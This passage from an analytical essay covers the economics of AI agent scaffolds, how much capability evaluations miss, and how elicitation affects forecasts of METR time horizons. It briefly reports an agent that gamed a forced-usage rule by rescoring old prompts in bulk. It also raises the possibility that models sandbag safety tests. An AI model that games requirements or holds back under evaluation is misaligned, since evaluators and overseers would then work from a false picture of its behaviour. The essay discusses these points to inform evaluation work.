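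Even so, a builder can earn a great deal before that happens. Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that has relied heavily on other companies' models. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026), and the deal closed on August 14 (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026). Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts the price at 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue, which implies revenue of about $4 billion a year.

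Sacra also estimates Cursor's gross margin at about −20%, which means the company spent roughly $1.20 to provide its service for every dollar of revenue. Cursor had already made training its own model a priority, and the deal promised it far more computing power for this. The deal also gave SpaceX's AI business, xAI, a huge record of programmers' edits, which could help its Grok models catch up at writing code. Part of the $60 billion therefore paid for data and customers, so the price doesn't show what the scaffold alone was worth.

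Cursor's dependence on its suppliers soon became a problem. In September, OpenAI ended its partnership with Cursor because it didn't trust Elon Musk's company to follow its terms of service, according to Simplify's summary of a Wired report. OpenAI had expected Cursor to bring in more than $1 billion a year. A company that builds on someone else's model can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its scaffold.

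A supplier can also make a rival scaffold more expensive to use. In Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blogger complains that a Claude subscription covers Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications but not third-party scaffolds. When the blogger logged in to Pi, one such scaffold, with a subscription, a message warned that Anthropic would charge for this use by the token. The post is openly hostile to Anthropic, but the message is specific. If a $100 monthly subscription covers work that would cost $300 by the token, a rival scaffold has to be worth $200 a month more to the customer than Claude Code.

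These examples suggest that sellers of scaffolds keep only part of the benefit they create. That is a reason to expect too little spending on scaffolding, but the examples don't show that spending is too low. Cursor attracted an enormous amount of money despite all these problems.

### Where the money goes

Few public figures exist on scaffold spending, partly because the same engineers often work on the scaffold, the product and the model. Even with better figures, comparing total spending on scaffolds and training would not show whether scaffolds get too little. Casado (2025), in *Bitter Economics*, argues that small AI teams can turn very large sums into better systems by buying data and computing power. Extra money helps ordinary software projects less, because adding people to a complicated project often slows it down. If this is right, scaffolds should receive a small share of spending,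 since the tenth million dollars spent on one may achieve very little.

Casado is an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, and his essay is about AI and software in general. Repeated sampling and automatic scaffold search don't fit his description, because both can use a lot of compute without more engineers. But his argument explains how investors could put most of their money into models without overlooking anything.

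*Models are commoditising*, by the software consultancy Softwire, argues that the leading models are becoming interchangeable and are already good enough for most work, so profits will shift to the tools, data and permissions around them. It compares this with the 1980s, when cheap copies of IBM's personal computer left most of the profit to Intel, which made the chips, and Microsoft, which made the operating system. Softwire builds software for clients, so it would gain from such a shift. The comparison is also imperfect because IBM owned neither Intel nor Microsoft, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own scaffolds and could keep much of the profit even if it did shift.

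Many people are working on scaffolds. More than a dozen research papers on how to compare, build or optimise them appeared in 2026, and programmers can choose among Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Pi, Goose and several others. Some of these are free, so their makers are investing without charging users. In programming, at least, the risk that many teams are building the same thing may be greater than the risk of too little investment.

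### Training a model with its developer's scaffold

A model's developer keeps more of the gain from a scaffold than an outside company does, because it can improve the model and scaffold together and sell them as one product. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a good reason to invest in their own scaffolds, even if competition also pushes them to move quickly to the next model. They have less reason to make sure a new model works well in other people's scaffolds.

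Ronacher found a possible example in July 2026. Pi's editing tool takes a file name and a list of changes, each with the old text and the new text. Two new Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that the tool doesn't have, such as "requireUnique" or "oldText2". The change itself was usually correct, but Pi rejected the call because of the extra field and prompted the model to retry. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake.

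The fault never appeared when Ronacher simply asked a model to edit a file, but it did appear in long sessions, after the model had read several files, diagnosed a problem and begun a change of many lines. When Ronacher continued one user's recorded session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. The errors stopped when he turned on strict mode, a setting in which Anthropic's servers apparently prevent the model from writing fields that aren't in the tool's definition.

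Ronacher thinks the models invent fields because Anthropic now trains them in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's editing tool takes one piece of old text, one piece of new text and an optional setting to replace every occurrence. Claude Code also silently discards unknown fields. If a model invents a field during training, the edit still works and the model still gets its reward, so training doesn't teach it to stop. The model may also have learned that an edit can end with one optional field. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model makes up a new name each time, which would explain why Ronacher saw so many different ones.

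This explanation fits the details well, but Anthropic hasn't published how it trains its models, and Ronacher presents it as a hypothesis. The OpenAI Codex models he tested didn't have the problem, though he had no access to the newest one. The errors also did little direct harm, since a rejected call leads to another attempt and turning on strict mode removed them. However, Anthropic limits the complexity of tool definitions in strict mode, so some scaffolds may be unable to use it.

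If training of this kind becomes common, it would lower the retention fraction, r, of outside scaffolds even if the new model still needed them. A part could stop working properly because the model was trained with a different version of it. A company that expects this at every release has less reason to build its own tools and more reason to copy the developer's.

Broader tests haven't found a large disadvantage so far. METR's simple general scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex in its February 2026 comparison, although Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised those products for their own models. METR had also seen no major improvements when it tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All these models are older than the two that Ronacher found at fault. In Li and colleagues' later tests, Claude Opus 5 didn't always do best in Claude Code.

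### Academic research that dates quickly

Academics who want their work to last have a different reason to avoid careful scaffold work on a particular model. A study may take a year to publish, and by then developers have released several new models. A result about how one scaffold helped one model may no longer interest anyone, while a first test of a new model attracts attention immediately.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in 18,574 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. It used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the leading model, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

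These figures depend heavily on dates that Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate, because most papers don't give test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may be more careful in other ways, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, which suggests that many researchers pay little attention to the set-up.

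The audit didn't test why researchers chose the models they did. Slow publication, cost and lack of access are possible reasons. Many of the researchers were measuring how well a model answers medical or legal questions and never intended to build an agent. The audit is therefore good evidence that academic results become outdated quickly, but only weak evidence that academics invest too little in scaffolds. The many scaffold papers of 2026 suggest that the incentives against this work are too weak to keep researchers away.

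### Evaluators with small budgets

Independent evaluators have the clearest incentive problem because their results are a public good. Governments, companies and researchers can all use a published measurement without paying for it, so the evaluator's budget may have little to do with the measurement's value.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon measure, reports that METR staff spent around two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolding for each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. METR considers its results a reasonable lower bound and warns that some models may be somewhat more capable than they appeared.

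The paper values an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google salary. At that rate, the work on each of the two models cost roughly $11,000 to $17,000. That is far less than developers spend on a leading model, and well below the $100,000 cost of the scaffold in the investment example.

METR's current procedure also has to fit a tight schedule. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run about 1,000 attempts on the main tasks and check them for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. As of its May 2026 update, METR had not published measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it cites limited capacity as a reason for such gaps. Spending an extra month improving the scaffold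 for one model could prevent METR from testing another.

A small scaffolding budget may be reasonable. METR gained little from its own scaffold work in 2024 or from trying Claude Code and Codex in 2026, so a few more engineer-weeks might not have made much difference on its mostly software-related tasks.

Extra compute may be a better use of money. In METR's 2025 paper, more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. METR could have paid for many more attempts, or much longer ones, and still spent less than the expert's fee. METR notes that better use of this compute might substantially change the scores.

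### Programming and everything else

The case for underinvestment is more convincing outside programming. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in the United States. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. The table shows three fields that receive little attention even though most of the work in them is done on computers.

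| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers choose tasks mainly for convenience, favouring those with clear instructions and easily checked results. But benchmarks are only a rough guide to investment, because a law firm can spend heavily on an agent without publishing any tests, and better programming agents also help people build software for other fields.

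Some researchers make a similar argument about two well-known tests of agents. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, and in the AI Village, several agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals in public. Agents in both often make basic mistakes, such as losing track of the original goal. The researchers see far fewer such mistakes in Claude Code, and guess that its scaffold took at least ten times as many hours to build as the scaffolds in the two tests. Anthropic earns a lot from programming and has also trained its models intensively for it. The researchers think subagents and better tools would remove many of the mistakes in the other two settings.

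Sceptics accept that more work went into Claude Code but doubt that this explains the difference. Models are generally worse at operating a computer through its screen than at writing code, so an agent would make more mistakes in the AI Village even with an equally good scaffold. Those who blame a lack of effort concede that working from screenshots is unnatural for a language model and uses many tokens. Some sceptics also doubt that the best scaffold available in three years would help the AI Village more than a model released in six months.

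Neither side has tested this directly by putting serious engineering work into one of these settings while keeping the model fixed. Results from elsewhere suggest such work could help. Ursekar and colleagues' automatic searches, for example, produced large gains when the starting scaffold was simple and much smaller gains when it was already good. Fields that have received little work are more likely to have only simple scaffolds.

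Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, expects that people in other jobs will be able to hand over whole tasks to an AI that works with the same tools they use, as programmers can (Fortune, 2026). Cursor would benefit if he were right. If companies in other fields are waiting to copy what has worked for programmers, their low spending so far could be sensible. They avoid paying for early mistakes, but they go without the benefits while they wait.

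The cost of checking results also differs between fields. A programming team can often use tests it already has, while a law firm may have to pay a lawyer to read every contract an agent drafts. If that review costs nearly as much as having the lawyer draft the contract, the firm has little to gain from a scaffold, even if the model has a lot of untapped ability.

### Telling waiting from neglect

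A company that has spent nothing on a scaffold may be waiting for a better model, or it may have neglected the problem. If it is waiting for good reasons, it expects the next model to replace planners, reminders and other workarounds. It should still collect test cases and connect the agent to its records, because those are likely to remain useful. If it has done neither, waiting for the next model doesn't explain why it has spent nothing.

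A company that postponed a project in March because a new model was coming should try that model on the failed task soon after it arrives. If nobody has done so by September, the company wasn't really waiting for the model. Researchers could look for this pattern in project records, along with what each team expected to gain and what it later measured.

Returns on finished scaffolds would be less reliable evidence. Companies usually build the most promising scaffolds first and talk about those that worked, so a high average return doesn't mean the next project would be profitable.

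An experiment could avoid this problem. Suppose 100 companies with unreliable agents apply for a month of free help from an experienced engineer, and a lottery gives it to half of them. Researchers then track savings at all 100 through the next two model releases. If the help is worth much more than the engineer's monthly cost, the companies had been spending less than was in their own interest. If the other 50 catch up as soon as the next model arrives, before the help has paid for itself, they were right to wait. To find out whether society spends too little, the researchers would also have to measure how much other companies gained by copying the results.

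## How much capability current tests miss

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performs now and the best it can do. If the gap is small, a company loses little by neglecting its scaffold. Estimates of the gap vary widely, partly because people count two other things as part of it.

### Untapped, unused and unreleased ability

Suppose an insurer's agent settles 50% of claims correctly. The model it runs on would settle 60% with a better scaffold that nobody has written yet. Published tests show that a newer model, already on sale, would settle 70%, but the insurer hasn't switched. An AI company has an unreleased model that would settle 85%.

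Only the ten points that the unwritten scaffold would add are an elicitation gap. The newer model's extra ability is already known, and the insurer could start using it by changing its subscription. The insurer can't use the laboratory's model until its developer releases it. Adding the three together would mislead anyone choosing between building and waiting, because a large elicitation gap is a reason to build, while a much stronger unreleased model is a reason to wait.

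When a model is new, gains from learning to use it better are easy to confuse with gains from further training. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what the newly released GPT-4 could do (quoted in Willison, 2023). He expected people to discover the rest over the following years. They did discover a lot, but OpenAI also kept training GPT-4, and METR (2024) found that this training added more capability than METR's own scaffolds did. Some of the difference between GPT-4's first month and its second year therefore came from new weights.

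### Why a score is only a minimum

AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time* distinguishes a chatbot's capability from its behaviour. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. If an agent solves a task without cheating, its model has the ability, but a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

Let s(e) be a model's average score with set-up e, which includes the prompt, the tools and the rest of the scaffold. Let S be the highest average score that any set-up could reach within a given budget. The elicitation gap is then

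S − s(e)

A tester can measure s(e) but not S, because the possible set-ups include every prompt and program that anyone could write. S is at least as high as the best score found so far. Trying another hundred set-ups may produce a higher score. If it doesn't, the tester has some evidence, but not proof, that S is not much higher than the best score found.

Some early scores turned out to be far below what the models could do. Starace cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The lower score understated the model's capability by at least 29 points, and nobody knows whether 62.2% was its limit.

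S also depends on the budget, because an agent can solve more tasks if it may try each one several times. An estimate of the gap therefore means little without a stated budget. A test's rules can also exclude whole methods. In its 2024 study, METR could not include agents like LATS, which submit several answers and learn from the feedback on each, because its tasks accepted only one submission.

A published score can also be too high, because the tester reported a lucky run or the agent looked up the answer. Even without these problems, a score shows a model's minimum capability only on the tasks in the test. A model that fixes 80% of the bugs in a benchmark may do worse on a company's own software, where the bug descriptions are vaguer and there is no test suite.

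### Learning a hidden judge's taste

One way to look for capability that tests miss is to make simple changes to an agent's set-up and see how much its score moves. In June 2026 researchers did this with a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a judge's secret criteria. The agent writes a prompt, a smaller model (Claude Haiku 4.5) uses it to write poems, and the judge, another copy of Opus 4.6, scores each poem. The agent can study the scores, change the prompt and try again. Each score uses one "label" from a fixed budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The agent's result is the judge's verdict on poems from its final prompt.

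An agent can do badly here because it learns little from each label or because it stops too soon. With larger budgets, Opus used more labels but a much smaller share of those available.

The first change was to tell the agent, in a few lines of text, that the judge's taste could be learned, that some prompt would score around 9, and that a score of about 4 was far from the best possible. A longer version added general advice, such as comparing good and bad examples and testing quite different ideas. Agents with these instructions scored higher without using more labels. With GPT-5.5 in place of Opus and a budget of 1,000 labels, telling the agent that high scores were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' normalised scale.

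The researchers then tried to keep the agent working for longer. The best methods shortened its history. One replaced the agent whenever it submitted a final answer, giving a fresh agent the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier scores. Another compacted the history every 40,000 tokens. Combining fresh starts with the longer instructions roughly doubled the original score at every budget and helped with all five judges tested.

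Simply demanding more effort worked poorly. One scaffold intercepted each submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs the agent said it had run out of useful ideas, although on average it had more than half its labels left. Another scaffold didn't let the agent finish until it had used 95% of its labels, so the agent rescored old prompts in very large batches to use them up. A manager agent that divided the budget among subagents didn't help, and neither did a long instruction to try really hard.

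Anthropic's engineers found that Opus 4.6 could build applications without restarts, but on the judging task it finished too early, and restarts helped a lot. The retention fraction of a context reset can evidently be zero for building web applications and well above zero for another task.

Some of the gain came from extra compute. With 1,000 labels, agents that had fresh starts or frequent compaction used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens as agents that had only the instructions. They improved at about the same rate per token but kept working for longer. The longer runs still help someone whose agent would otherwise stop, but they cost more for a team that pays by the token.

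Telling the agent that high scores are possible also gives it a fact that a user often doesn't have. Someone who wants a faster program can't promise that a version ten times as fast exists, and if it doesn't, the statement could send the agent on a long, expensive and fruitless search. A team could safely use such a statement if it knows what a good result looks like, for example because a competitor's program already runs at that speed.

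The findings probably extend to other work where an agent makes repeated attempts and gets a score for each, such as speeding up code or tuning another model's instructions. They are much weaker evidence about repairing a bug or answering a factual question, where the agent gets no running score. Nearly all the experiments used one model as the agent and poems as the product. The researchers regard the result as proof that such gains are possible, and want to test the methods on real work before claiming more.

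### What the audit of academic papers measures

The "publication elicitation gap" in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, despite its name, mostly reflects ability that is commercially available but unused. Their median figure of 10.45 points compares different models rather than different set-ups of the same model.

The points come from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which only differences between models are meaningful. Gringras and Salahshoor compared four pairs of similar models one major generation apart and found an average difference of about 12 points, so the median paper's best model was a little less than one generation behind.

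The audit scores only the best model in each paper, regardless of the prompt or tools used with it. A paper would have a lag of zero if it tested the leading model with a terrible prompt, but could have a lag of 20 points if it tested an old model with the best possible prompt and tools. None of the 10.45 points therefore comes from the choice of prompts or tools.

Some of the lag comes from authors choosing a cheaper model over a stronger one from the same family. In 4,014 papers, the developer had released a better model within 90 days of the one tested, and the better model was available by the audit's estimated test date. The median gap between the two models was 12.63 points, but almost two-thirds of these papers paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day removes most of those pairs and lowers the median to 8.54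 points.

Some papers still test only very old models. In about 9% of the papers from 2025, the best model was GPT-3.5 or earlier. Most of those papers named only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the true share may be lower.

Gringras and Salahshoor looked separately at test settings and found that papers seldom report them in full. Among full papers about models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied. Researchers who don't mention tools may still have provided them, so the missing details don't show that elicitation was poor, but they do prevent readers from judging how good it was.

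Gringras and Salahshoor also give an example of how the effects of weak settings might compound. In it, nine downgrades would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. They multiply the effects together, so nine settings that each preserve 90% of performance would together preserve 0.9⁹, or about 39%. But three of the nine steps come from comparisons that also switched to an older model, and the other six are estimates from related tests. The calculation also assumes that the losses are independent, though a model that can reason at length may partly make up for a poor prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor present the example as an illustration, and the 71-point drop should not be cited as a measured elicitation gap.

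The audit is more useful as a warning about how people read the literature. It estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A hospital manager who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis may be reading about a model that was already cheap and old at the time of the test. However, papers with negative conclusions did not, on average, test models that were further behind. The difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. An old model may still explain a particular failure, but only a new test could show whether it does.

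### Six to twelve months of hidden progress

In 2025 a sceptic of the large-overhang view made one of the few numerical estimates of the elicitation gap, the capability that leading models have but do not yet show. The sceptic thought the gap had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now elicits much of that capability. This should work well on tasks similar to those in training, provided users let the model think for about as long as it did in training. Developers put enormous effort into reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on it as on the original training run.

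The sceptic allowed for a larger gap on messy work that is hard to check, and suggested a way to estimate its maximum size. Suppose a model completes 80% of programming tasks that take a person two hours, but only 45% of purchasing tasks of the same length. If nobody has worked much on purchasing agents, a cautious estimate is that better elicitation could raise the 45% to 80%, a gap of 35 points. This method is useful, but it works only if the two kinds of task are about equally difficult for a model and better elicitation wouldn't raise the programming score much.

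The sceptic guessed that spending about as much on compute for a model as on a human worker, or much more, might produce the capabilities that ordinary use would offer 6 to 12 months later. The cost would make this mostly impractical.

Price trends offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at around a third of the cost. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, getting a result a year early costs five to ten times the later price, and getting it six months early costs two to three times. That would be affordable for many valuable jobs. But the calculation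 applies only to results that today's models can reach at some price, and they may be unable to do some of what next year's models will do, however much compute they use.

The replies were mostly about what the estimate leaves out. Those who thought the gap was larger argued that competition was widening it in some respects, even if the easiest improvements were gone. They still saw large gains from spending an hour on better prompts. Another critic pointed out that a high price for GPT-5's longest reasoning doesn't mean that spending more would achieve little. The sceptic had supported the claim about price much better than the claim about low returns.

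For safety tests, a different objection is that methods that bring out the abilities of today's models may gradually stop working on more advanced ones. A model might also hold back in ways testers don't recognise, without any clear sign of a hidden plan. Comparing hard tasks with familiar ones gives a sensible average estimate, but a developer who must rule out a dangerous ability needs more certainty.

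The experiment with the hidden judge came out after this exchange and provides some evidence for each side. Opus 4.6 had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, and adding a few sentences and a restart still doubled its score. But the task was unusual, the improved runs also used more tokens, and nobody has converted the doubling into months of progress.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

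OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how far a developer can go beyond an ordinary test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can verify.

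OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

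If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a century in total. They produced about 130 billion output tokens, more than 16,000 times the 8 million tokens that METR allowed Opus 4.5 for an attempt at a task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. At $3 million a task, a benchmark with 200 tasks would cost $600 million to run once. No independent evaluator can pay for that, so ordinary tests show almost nothing about what a model can do with this much compute.

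The model, as well as the arrangement of agents, contributed to the proof. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its best public model at the time, and switched to a further trained version partway through. Much of the ability behind the proof was therefore missing from the models on sale, so customers could not have elicited it.

OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They chose which versions of the problem to try, decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received this help.

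The agents also started from a promising human strategy. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method combines infinitely many well-behaved flows, arranged in layers, into one that breaks down. They had not managed to do this with a force smooth enough to meet the prize problem's requirements, but the agents did.

Even the decision to try depended on outside information. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began after its researchers heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem. A mistaken belief that a solution existed helped persuade OpenAI to spend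 millions of dollars looking for one. In the hidden-judge experiment, a model likewise did better once it had been told that success was possible.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work is arguably better evidence of untapped ability in public models. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. A week later they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations. A benchmark that gives a model one attempt and no expert partner would have missed this. But the two mathematicians contributed a great deal, and better models came out during the year, so nobody knows how much they could have achieved with the models they started with.

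The two projects may not be fully independent either. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

Two runs missing from OpenAI's account would help separate the causes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the same groups, prompts and number of tokens would show how much the new model mattered. Running 10,000 copies of the new model without messages between them would show how much coordination added beyond a very large number of attempts. According to OpenAI, the agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, so more than half went to work other than the Navier–Stokes proof.

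### Where the gap is probably small or large

Current tests probably miss little of a leading model's ability to repair software when it has a working scaffold and an ordinary budget. Developers train heavily on such tasks, and many people have already looked for improvements. METR gained little from using Claude Code or a larger token budget, and Ursekar and colleagues searched automatically for ways to improve a good scaffold and found little. All these efforts could have missed the same unknown method, but a gap of 20 or 30 points now seems unlikely under these conditions.

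The gap is probably larger on long, open-ended work where the agent decides when to stop. Examples include Opus 4.6's behaviour with the hidden judge and the gains newer models made with fuller scaffolds on ProgramBench. The gap is also likely to be large for small models, which often fail by repeating a command or formatting a reply badly, and in businesses that have built little more than a simple loop.

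When results are hard to check, the gap between measured and actual capability could be large and go unnoticed. If a company can't tell a good negotiation plan from a mediocre one, it can't tell whether a new prompt improved the agent's plans. It would need better ways to judge the plans before it could build a better scaffold, and it might then find that the model's plans had been good all along.

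Dangerous abilities should be considered separately. The sceptic who thought the general gap was stable also found it plausible that a determined effort could get existing models to give much more help with biological weapons. Few people can legitimately practise getting this kind of help, so testers have less shared experience to draw on than they do in programming. If a model's weights are open, other people can keep looking for dangerous abilities for years after the official test.

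A team can run a cheap check on its own agent before it builds anything. It can run 50 real tasks as usual, then run them again with five times the token budget, a truthful description of what a good result looks like, and a fresh start whenever the agent tries to finish. At $2 for an ordinary attempt, the check costs at most $600. If the success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the team can use the improved setup at once and rerun the tasks with one change at a time to see which changes it needs. If the rate hardly moves, the easy gains are probably gone, and the team can read the failed runs to see whether the agent lacked information or reasoned badly with what it had.

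## What the choice of scaffold does to capability forecasts

A team that waits for the next model relies on a forecast of what that model will be able to do. Governments and AI developers use similar forecasts to decide how soon to add safeguards. The best-known trend behind these forecasts is METR's time horizon, and every point on it measures a model in a particular scaffold. If the scaffold brings out only part of the model's ability, the point is too low. How much this distorts a forecast depends mainly on whether the missing part is growing or shrinking.

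### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

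The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how quickly an agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

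Forecasters plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and extend a straight line. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. A later results file gives 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over all years, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth is an observed pattern rather than an assumption of the method.

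The newest horizon estimates are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

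METR followed this with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

METR chooses a scaffold for each model, so the scaffold can vary across its trend. The one it chooses may not be the best available at the time.

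### What a hidden gap does to the trend

The fitted curve can convert a scaffold's gain from percentage points into time. Suppose a better scaffold had raised GPT-5's success rate on tasks at its 50% horizon from 50% to 55%. With a β of 0.56, its horizon would have grown by about 28%, which is 47 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A rise to 60% would have extended the horizon by 64%, or about 94 days. These figures assume that the scaffold improves the odds of success equally on short and long tasks. A scaffold that helps mainly with long tasks would extend the horizon further.

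More generally, suppose the best possible scaffold would give every model a horizon g times as long as the measured one. The line on the chart would then be too low but have the right slope. If the measured horizon doubles every D days, models would reach any given horizon D·log₂ g days earlier than the trend suggests. For example, if D is 131 and g is 2, they would reach it 131 days earlier.

A gap that changes also makes the slope wrong. If g goes from g₀ to g₁ over Y days, the true doubling time is

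1 / (1/D + log₂(g₁/g₀)/Y)

If the gap widens from 1.5 to 3 over two years, the measured trend shows 5.6 doublings when there were actually 6.6, so the true doubling time is about 111 days. If the gap instead shrinks from 3 to 1.5, one of the measured doublings came only from better elicitation, and the true doubling time is about 160 days.

The table shows how this affects a forecast of when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The forecast starts from a measured horizon of 12 hours.

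| Gap over the past two years | True horizon today | True doubling time | Days until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 131 days | 498 |
| Constant at 2 | 24 hours | 131 days | 367 |
| Widening from 1.5 to 3 | 36 hours | 111 days | 246 |
| Shrinking from 3 to 1.5 | 18 hours | 160 days | 513 |

A forecaster who ignores a widening gap underestimates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving, and here the forecast date comes out more than eight months late. With a shrinking gap, the forecaster still underestimates how capable models are but overestimates how fast they are improving, so the two errors nearly cancel. On longer forecasts they no longer do. A gap also can't shrink forever, and once it has closed, the measured trend has to slow to the true rate.

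### A forecast made with two levels of elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives separate forecasts for simple and elaborate scaffolds, and those for SWE-bench Verified can now be checked.

The method first uses a straight line to predict a leading model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The method then uses an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating. In tests on past data from other benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, though some of the test periods were only two months long.

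For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. They limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards.

For early 2026, the outcomes closest to these two conditions are 74%, which late-2025 models reached in Lieret and colleagues' minimal loop, and 80.8%, which Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6. The last column below divides the odds of success with the better scaffold by the odds with the simple one, because scores have less room to differ as they approach 100%.

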